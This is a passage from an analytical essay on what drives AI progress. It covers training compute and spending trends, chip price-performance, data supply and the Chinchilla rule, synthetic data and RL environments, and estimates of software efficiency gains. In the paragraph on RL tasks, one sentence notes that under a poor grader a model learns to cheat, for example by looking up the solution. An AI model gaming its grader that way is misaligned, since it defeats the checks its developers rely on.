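Between the first quarter and the last, spending rose 16-fold and performance per dollar 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold rose 40-fold. The chips' share of that growth, on a log scale, is ln 2.5 / ln 40, again about a quarter. These sales cover the whole industry rather than training alone, because they include chips that companies use to run finished models, but the agreement between the two calculations is reassuring.

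The match between 5.2 and 5 is partly luck, because estimates of training cost vary. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that costs have grown only 2.4 times a year since 2016, counting electricity and the share of the chips' working life used up in training. Combined with a 49% annual gain in price-performance, that would explain growth in computing power of 3.6 times a year rather than 5. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the price of the hardware in leading AI supercomputers grew even more slowly, by 1.9 times a year from 2019 to 2025. Part of the difference comes from longer training, which makes a model more expensive even if the machine costs the same.

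Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 in a way that shows training time separately:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 times | 41% |
| Longer training | 1.53 times | 33% |

The first row measures speed per chip, not per dollar, so it isn't quite price-performance, though its share is similar. Longer training is also a kind of spending, because a chip used on one model for six months can't be used on another during that time. Unlike a budget, training time has a natural limit, and Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. Once runs stop getting longer, growth would fall from 5 times a year to between 3.3 and 3.6 times a year unless developers add chips faster.

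Lower precision also changes the split, this time in favour of chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts chips at a fixed 32-bit precision and notes that real training may be faster because it typically uses shorter numbers. Epoch AI's measure accounts for precision by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or 2,000 trillion with 8-bit numbers, therefore gets the same score for both. But estimates of training compute count every operation as one FLOP, whatever its precision, so a developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 can double the FLOP that a dollar buys without changing measured price-performance. To the extent that developers have made such switches, better chips account for more than a quarter of the growth, although some of the gain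 is also due to the programmers who worked out how to train with less precise numbers.

### How estimates of the trend have changed

Some sources still cite older, faster growth rates. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, which comes from OpenAI's 2018 analysis. That analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The estimate is based on just 15 systems.

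Growth then appeared to stall. As Sevilla and colleagues recount, another researcher pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, which used the most compute of any 2020 model, had taken only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero three years earlier. Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems and divided the history into three eras. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months afterward. From late 2015 they saw a separate group of very large models, built by big companies, which started at about 100 times the compute of the rest and doubled only every 10 months. They were "not confident" about treating this group as distinct.

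Epoch AI returned to the question in 2024 with three times as much data and looked at the ten largest models at any given time. Their training compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to 2024, but growth slowed to a factor of 4.2 a year after about 2018. The later figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers it to 3.3, because they raise the starting point. The training compute of language models grew faster than that of the largest models overall until it caught up in about mid-2020, and has since grown by a factor of about 5 a year.

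| Analysis | Models and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Largest training runs, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Most models, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Very large models, 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest models, 2018 to 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2 times |
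| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

Epoch AI once estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took more than 10^23 FLOP, over ten times as much as any model before the AlphaGo pair. Its table of notable models now lists 6.5 × 10^20, less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate. With the new figure, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months, and OpenAI's trend looks like an artifact of its last data point.

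OpenAI was right that the computing power used for training grew very fast after 2012, but wrong to expect that pace to last. The same table lists 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP for a Google translation system from September 2016. That is 14,000 times AlexNet's total from four years earlier, which implies a doubling time of 3.5 months. Epoch AI tentatively explains the burst as researchers catching up with the computing power already available. Their early experiments were small, so they could scale up quickly with modest clusters of GPUs. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

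The budgets fit this account. AlexNet's two cards cost $1,000 together. OpenAI believed that by 2018 the largest training runs used hardware worth several million dollars. That is more than a thousand times as much, but a large company could still easily afford it. Another thousandfold increase would bring the cost to billions of dollars.

Price-performance that improves by 49% a year doubles about every 21 months. Training compute grew at almost exactly that pace before 2010, in the oldest of the three eras, as one would expect if researchers had roughly constant budgets and bought better machines as they appeared. On these figures, chips in the deep learning era improve no faster than training compute grew before it, and the extra growth in training compute comes from bigger budgets and longer runs.

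### Spending as an investment decision

Training compute has therefore grown mostly because companies chose to spend more. Training budgets grow 3.5 times a year because managers and investors expect larger models to earn back their cost, not because of anything in the physics of chips, and this growth can stop within a year or two if they change their minds. If budgets stopped rising, as Sevilla expects them to eventually, training compute would double about every 21 months at current rates, instead of every 5 months.

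OpenAI credited the growth in computing power up to 2018 mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, because few teams had the infrastructure to train on more. In the next two years, the largest projects used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. New methods and faster connections between chips then raised the limit. Before that, developers could not have made good use of the extra hardware a bigger budget would have bought.

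Supporters of the convergence argument can reply that companies spend more on compute because each dollar buys more of it and because earlier models worked. If so, dividing the credit between chips and money is misleading, since better chips cause some of the spending. The role of price is hard to dispute, because computing power that costs $1 billion in today's GB300s would have cost about $37 billion in P100s in 2016. It is difficult to imagine anyone approving that much for a language model.

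The timing of chip sales supports only half of this reply. Between early 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, performance per dollar barely changed, yet quarterly spending on AI chips rose sevenfold. Over the next 18 months, performance per dollar more than doubled, but spending grew only 2.2-fold. The H100 offered only about 27% more performance per dollar than its predecessor, the A100, which is not enough to explain a sevenfold rise. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had by then shown what large models could do. Two short periods are not enough to establish how buyers respond to prices, but in these two, the visible results seem to have mattered much more than cheaper chips.

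Growth in compute therefore depends on growth in capability, as well as the other way round. The money keeps coming as long as new models impress customers. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending on compute is growing fourfold each year. OpenAI's is growing threefold. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build.

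Even the richest buyers can't keep increasing their spending on computing power for long from earnings alone. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash their businesses generate in the third quarter of 2026. After that, further growth would depend increasingly on their savings and on how much lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn.

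## Internet-scale data as a cause of progress

Developers pay for every chip, but for most of the deep learning era data cost them very little, because people had already put it on the internet for other reasons. The internet first supplied photographs, which people had to label, and then text, which language models can learn from without labels.

### Building ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began work on ImageNet in 2007, as a new professor at Princeton. Her previous dataset had 9,000 images in 101 categories. According to Understanding AI, she had seen algorithms do better with larger and more varied datasets. A vision scientist had estimated that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, and Li wanted to cover all of them. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and kept the roughly 22,000 that name countable things.

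Li's team found candidate pictures for ImageNet with Google's image search, and people then checked that each one showed what it was supposed to. The job would have taken Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut that to two years. Three workers looked at each of the 14 million images. The internet therefore provided the workforce as well as the pictures, and Li could hardly have built ImageNet a few years earlier.

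Few researchers were interested at first. A mentor told Li she had taken the idea "way too far", and the 2009 conference that accepted her paper gave it a poster instead of a talk. Li then started an annual contest using 1.4 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and fewer in 2011, and the winners barely improved on existing methods. ImageNet had been public for three years before AlexNet demonstrated its value, so the data was clearly not enough by itself.

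### Text that labels itself

A language model learns by reading the start of a passage and predicting the next token. The passage contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The sentence "the cat sat on the mat" provides five predictions, starting with "cat" after "the" and "sat" after "the cat". This is why Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts each token as a data point for a language model, but a whole picture as one for an image model.

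GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, more than 20,000 times the number of images in ImageNet. The usual raw material for such datasets is Common Crawl, a public archive of over 250 billion web pages, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022).

### Wissner-Gross's comparison of datasets and algorithms

Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in 2016, in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, that AI breakthroughs had been held up by a lack of data. He took six famous results and looked up how old the main algorithm and main dataset behind each were at the time.

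| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess win over Kasparov, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's near-human object recognition, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
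| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |
| Average | About 18 years | Under 3 years |

Six cases are few, but chance is less of a problem than how Wissner-Gross chose them, since even the newest algorithm was older at the time of its breakthrough than the oldest dataset was at the time of its own. He picked from the most publicised advances, so his list has no large datasets that led nowhere and no algorithms that worked as soon as someone invented them. A year after he published it, AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without using any human games.

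The dates also depend on which version is counted. He dates an algorithm from its earliest recognisable ancestor, but a dataset from its latest version. Watson's documents count as one year old because its developers had last updated them a year earlier, although Wikipedia, one of the main sources, was ten years old. GoogLeNet used a variant of a 25-year-old design, but it also owed a lot to AlexNet, which was two years old and newer than ImageNet.

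GPT-3, which came after the essay, reverses the pattern. Its network design, the transformer, was three years old, while Common Crawl, a source of its training data, had been collecting web pages since at least 2013. A defender of the theory could instead date the data from the filtered version that OpenAI prepared for GPT-3, so how well the theory fits depends heavily on which dates are chosen in hindsight.

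Even a correctly measured short lag would not prove that a lack of data had held back progress. Teams often collect data for a project they have already decided on, and Google probably did so for its translation system. Wissner-Gross also didn't measure the age of the hardware, which may have been even newer than the data.

He also suggested that, given the right datasets, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough to pass standardised exams within a few years. Web text turned out to be the right dataset. But GPT-4, which passed many such exams in 2023, also needed the transformer, which Google published in 2017, and about 3,000 times the training compute of the largest 2016 language model in Epoch AI's table.

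### The Chinchilla rule

For a few years after the transformer appeared, developers made their models larger without training them on much more data. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 smaller models to find the best use of a fixed amount of compute. They concluded that when the number of weights doubles, the number of tokens should double too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb as 20 tokens per weight.

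Training compute is 6 × weights × tokens, so with 20 tokens per weight it comes to 120 × weights². Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The best model for that budget would have had

weights = √(5.76 × 10^23 / 120) ≈ 69 billion

tokens = 20 × 69 billion ≈ 1.4 trillion

DeepMind trained almost exactly this model and called it Chinchilla. With a quarter of Gopher's weights and more than four times its data, it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects. Gopher, trained with the same amount of compute, had scored 60.0%.

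The rule follows from a scaling law, a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their models' errors:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for one that has read too little. At a fixed budget, shrinking one penalty enlarges the other. If the exponents α and β are equal, the total is lowest where the two penalties match, which means that

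(D / N)^α = B / A

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the budget, so the best ratio of tokens to weights doesn't either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, a 2025 analysis of the rule, finds that with exponents of about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A. The equality of the exponents is an empirical finding that other groups have replicated, though *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) notes that a lower ratio works best with higher-quality text.

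Under the rule, tokens grow with the square root of training compute, so if compute grows fivefold a year, data must grow about 2.2 times (√5). Villalobos and colleagues measured language model datasets growing 2.4 times a year from 2010 to 2024. Bengio and colleagues' figure is 2.5, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives tenfold growth every three years, or 2.2 times a year. An Epoch AI estimate of 3.7 is the outlier.

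The match suggests that datasets grew mostly because developers had more compute. The older advice from 2020 was to use only 1.8 times as much data for each tenfold increase in compute. At today's pace of compute growth, that would have meant only 1.5 times as much data each year.

Developers now often train models on far more than the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per weight, a practice called overtraining. Llama 3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, was trained on 214 tokens per weight, according to Epoch AI. A small overtrained model costs more to train than it needs to, but it is cheap to run for millions of users. Overtraining also uses up text faster than the rule requires.

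### A stock of text that hardly grows

The stock of human-written text grows only as fast as people write, no matter how quickly developers increase the share they use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that text on the web grows by 0% to 10% a year. The number of internet users rises by only 2% to 4% a year, and the average user doesn't seem to write much more than before.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates the stock of text on the web starting from Google's index of roughly 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives some 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the median estimate is 510 trillion. Assuming that only 10% to 40% of this is good enough to train on leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Training on the same text more than once can be worth up to five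 times as much data. With both adjustments, the paper's estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion.

The largest datasets in early 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens. If they grew 2.4 times a year, they would reach 300 trillion, the estimated stock of text, in just under four years. The median forecast for a training run that uses the whole stock is therefore 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Moderate overtraining brings the median forward to 2027. Even a large error in the estimated stock would change the date little, because ten times as much text would last only another 2.6 years.

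Epoch AI's earlier forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, wrongly expected high-quality text to run out in 2024, with 90% intervals that ended by early 2026. It assumed that half of good text came from curated sources such as books and papers, so it counted only about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, and that training on the same text a few times did little harm. The amount of usable text depends on what developers know how to do with it, so the newer estimate could also be too low.

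Progress would continue for a time after developers ran out of new text, because they could keep enlarging their models while training them on the same text. Epoch AI calculates that this could match the effect of up to another hundredfold increase in compute, or nearly three years of growth at the current pace, before the gains level off.

The datasets that developers have disclosed since then suggest that growth may already have slowed:

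| Model | Release | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 0.3 trillion |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen 3 | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |

The figures from 2024 onwards come from *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download. From GPT-3 to Llama 4 Scout, the record number of training tokens grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year. No model on the list exceeded Scout's total in the next ten months. About half of Kimi K2.5's tokens came from a mixture of text and images, so its total overstates how much text it was trained on.

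Ten months is a short time, and the companies with the strongest models rarely publish their token counts. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, but that is four times the next-largest entry and looks more like an estimate than a disclosed count.

By Villalobos and colleagues' estimates, 40 trillion tokens is between a fifth and four-fifths of the distinct usable text. Bengio and colleagues estimate that there are only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, and several models have already been trained on more than that. Those models must have used repeated, lower-quality or machine-written text, unless the estimate is too strict.

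Other kinds of data are plentiful but harder to use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that video could add 1 to 10 quadrillion tokens, but a frame of video carries less meaning than a paragraph. Private messages would add about a quadrillion tokens of text. Villalobos and colleagues think developers are unlikely to get these messages, because rival companies hold them and using them would gravely violate people's privacy.

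### Filtered, synthetic and paid-for data

Developers have responded partly by using less of the web. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues describe, a model did best after researchers threw away 90% of the raw web text. Training repeatedly on the best tenth worked at least as well as adding the rest back.

Developers have also begun to generate training text with other models. Meta used no synthetic text in the main training of Llama 3.1 in 2024. By late 2025, it made up 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, a model from the startup Arcee. For its Nemotron-3 Nano, Nvidia had a language model rewrite web pages using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Rewriting may make pages easier to learn from, but it can't add much knowledge to them.

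Synthetic data is more useful where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a million mathematics or programming problems, and developers can keep the solutions that pass. Creative writing and strategic planning have no such check, and Bengio and colleagues warn of "model collapse", in which errors build up as models train on one another's output.

Human experts can write material that models can't yet produce, but not at the scale of the web. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. AI companies instead pay for small amounts of difficult material. The Information describes PhDs who spend hours writing answers to hard problems. Scale AI, long one of the main suppliers of such data, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and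 RL for Science*.

AI companies' newest data purchases are tasks and environments for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model works in an environment, such as a copy of a shopping website or a folder of faulty code. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI's newsletter, found that a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A simple website replica costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000.

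Tasks also stop being useful as models improve, so developers have to keep buying harder ones. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always completes, because all its attempts get the same score. Several interviewees wanted a model to start with a success rate of at least 2% to 3% on a task, and one suggested dropping the task once the rate reached around 70%. The interviewees said that checking quality was the main obstacle to making more tasks. If the grader is poor, a model learns to cheat, for example by looking up the solution.

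Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic now each spend billions on data, including environments. Compute still costs far more, with OpenAI's research computing budget for 2026 projected at about $19 billion. Epoch AI expected developers to spend more on data than on compute if data became the bottleneck, and by that test data has not become the bottleneck.

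Until about 2025, "internet-scale data" was a fair description of a growing input, though the growth came from developers using more of the internet. Text from the web can't sustain that growth for much longer. Companies are clearly making and buying more data, but nobody has shown that this data grows at a steady exponential rate, and it has no obvious unit of measurement. For example, a web comment and a $2,000 programming task may contain the same number of tokens. Researchers usually measure the benefit of better data by how much training compute it saves, so the benefit counts as software progress.

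## Software progress, and whether the three inputs are separate

Saved compute is a convenient unit for software progress because it works equally well for a new network design, a better training method or a cleaner dataset. On a chart of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, models that share a recipe (the same algorithms and data) lie on a line that rises to the right. A better recipe reaches each level of capability with less compute, so its line lies to the left. The horizontal distance between the lines is the compute efficiency gain. If the old recipe needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a score and the new one needs 3 × 10^24, the gain is a factor of 3.

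Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so it counts the saving as extra compute. A developer who uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP with the new recipe gets a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with the old one. If the developer also has five times as much compute as a year ago, effective compute has grown 15-fold (5 × 3) in a year.

Forecasters still reason this way. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. They round the product down to 10 and note that another decade of such growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

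This calculation treats software as separate from compute, so the lines on the chart are parallel. A recipe that saves two-thirds of the compute for a small model also saves two-thirds for a large one. Developers don't take this for granted. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing every change to the model's recipe, including changes to the data, on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. Beam's developers kept a change only if the savings held up from one size to the next.

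### Estimates of software progress

A developer can measure the gain from one change by experiment, but the combined gain across the industry is harder to measure, and most estimates of it come from comparing existing models.

The simplest way to measure software progress is to pick a score and track how much compute models need to reach it. In an early example, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year (described in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*).

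This method can give absurd answers when there are few models to compare. Anson Ho gives the example of GPT-5 in a 2026 review of the evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

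The other method fits a scaling law with a time term. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced D, the number of tokens, with

effective tokens = D × e^(g × years)

where g is the rate at which better software stretches the data, and did the same for the weights. A newer model therefore counts as if it were larger and had read more text. They fitted this formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 22 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar estimate for image recognition of nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25.

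Between 2014 and 2023, this rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so the two together imply a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. Ho and colleagues warned against taking the 22,000 figure literally, because they did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data.

Those estimates rely on how well models predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted a broader measure of capability. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, which is also the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and assumed that

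capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the small and large models in each family share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the amount of extra compute that would have had the same effect is

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 times

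The estimate of software progress is very sensitive to k, which is in the exponent. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and progress by a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and progress by a factor of 20 a year.

Anson Ho's review also lists estimates by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The first three ranges below are 95% intervals, and the last two are 80%.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
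|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 times |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

Unlike most of the estimates it draws on, Ho's best guess is meant to cover post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, which includes reinforcement learning. His 80% range is wide. With compute growing fivefold a year, it implies that effective compute grows between 10 and 250 times a year. Over three years, that compounds to between a thousandfold and a 16-million-fold increase.

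### Sources of the uncertainty

Each model in such an analysis needs a release date, a capability score and a training compute figure. Leading developers often keep the compute figure secret, and models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, which then can't measure further progress.

A bigger problem is that newer models usually have both better software and more compute, so it is hard to tell from the historical record what either would have done alone. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) explains how this can bias the results. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. But some are ahead, and developers probably consider the quality of their software when deciding how much data to use. If those with worse software compensate with more data, data looks less useful than it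 is, and the formula attributes some of the gains from data to the passage of time.

There is some sign of this. In experiments that hold the software fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill tentatively concludes that the rate could be nine times too high. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would reduce a threefold yearly gain to 13% a year. But he also notes that the bias could go the other way if developers with the best software also have the most data, and that the two exponents may differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 estimate, calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

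Most estimates also understate progress because they miss much of the gain from post-training. On some benchmarks, the post-training used in early reasoning models improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have. But developers may train models specifically to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate progress.

Ho still thinks "several times a year" is about right, partly because different methods support it and partly because of simple comparisons. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU. From such models, he estimates that software improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

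### Gains that grow with compute

If software became 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to find the improvements responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed.

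Most of the gains were small. A newer function inside the neurons saved a factor of 1.17, and a better way of encoding the order of words saved 1.44. The best method of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range saved 1.87 compared with the worst. Together, the changes they tested saved less than a factor of 10, and they estimated from other papers that the changes they hadn't tested would add less than another factor of 10. That still left a factor of more than 200 to explain.

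The gains also didn't multiply as expected. Based on separate tests, four of the changes should together have cut compute by a factor of 3.43, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Testing changes one at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each contributed.

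The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a leading design for language before the transformer, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

They identified one other change whose benefit depends on scale. The Chinchilla rule replaced the 2020 advice to put most extra compute into larger models. They calculated that the two approaches are about equally efficient at around 10^20 FLOP, but that the Chinchilla rule is nearly 10 times more efficient at 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

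That last figure is where they place the compute frontier in 2025, based on a trend line for notable models that runs well below the record. Extrapolated to that scale, the combined gain from all the improvements since the LSTM is a factor of 21,400. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla rule for nearly 10, together 91% of the gain on a log scale. For 2023, when the frontier was lower, the total was 6,930, or about 2.2 times a year, though the current version of the paper also gives 3,360.

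These totals depend on a very long extrapolation, which makes them uncertain. The largest transformers in the experiments used about 10^18 FLOP and the largest LSTMs less than 10^17, so the 2025 figure lies at least five orders of magnitude beyond anything the researchers trained. In their sensitivity test, a 25% change in the difference between the two slopes moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. They also acknowledge that better tuning might have narrowed the gap, since few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs.

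The evidence that some gains grow with compute is stronger than the evidence for how large those gains are. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier study of speech models that also found a steeper line for transformers, although another comparison of designs found little difference. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) adds the example of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this design saves a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage grows with compute, one estimating a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP.

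Forethought also calculates that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, which can only happen once.

### Better data counted as better software

Besides scale, model designs give another reason to doubt that software progress consists of a steady flow of new algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If software became 10 times more efficient each year, it should have improved about a million times over that period, but as Ho's review points out, the two models' designs don't look different enough to explain that.

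*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, argues that much of the difference comes from the training data. Millidge writes that Qwen 3 has almost the same design and training set-up as Llama 2, a 2023 model, yet performs much better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen 3 was trained on far more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge acknowledges arguing from experience rather than measurement, and suggests an experiment that trains old and new designs on old and new data.

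*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), a study on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment much like this. Its researchers took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each model. They scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets. Over the six years, newer data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and newer model recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase.

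If the two gains multiplied, the 2025 recipe with the 2025 data would be about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 pair. The researchers measured a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over six years, and about 20 times at the upper end of their error bars. They describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a model effect accounts for 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add up in test scores needn't multiply when converted to compute, and here the joint gain was clearly smaller than the product of the two.

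The split between data and models may be different at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to spare for low-quality data, so filtering helps them most, and Forethought cites a paper's claim that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of datasets at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, closer to the scale of real products, in which most common web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. But that comparison also produced a new dataset with a claimed tenfold gain, so better data still seems to matter at that scale.

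Some gains that seem to come from data actually come from compute used to train another model. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. According to Ho's review, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, not the large one, so the result looks like a software gain of more than 30 times. The same applies to synthetic data written by a stronger model.

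### What gets counted twice

The third premise of the convergence argument is that compute, data and software are separate inputs whose effects multiply. Taken literally, this means multiplying yearly growth of 5 times for compute, 2.5 times for datasets and, say, 3 times for software, to get 37.5. But training on more tokens takes more compute, so growth in compute already includes larger datasets, and software progress already includes better ones. A separate data factor would count these gains twice, so the correct product is 5 times 3, or 15. Genewein and colleagues avoid this mistake by leaving data out, as does *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*.

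Even the product of two factors is misleading when gains depend on scale. Suppose the advantage of a new design doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that advantage grows 1.6-fold a year, even if researchers have no new ideas. A forecaster who measured software progress would find a gain of 60% a year and might project it separately, although growth in compute caused all of it.

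Gundlach and colleagues calculate something close to this for real designs. They consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The rate of software progress they find depends on the starting point. Efficiency improves by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with transformers that lack the mixture-of-experts design, because they assume that design always doubles efficiency.

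Multiplying can still describe the past correctly, as long as the software gain was measured at the scale developers actually used. The trouble comes in forecasts where compute slows down. If budgets stopped growing and compute increased only as fast as chips get cheaper, by 49% a year, two separate trends would give growth in effective compute of

1.49 × 3 ≈ 4.5 times a year

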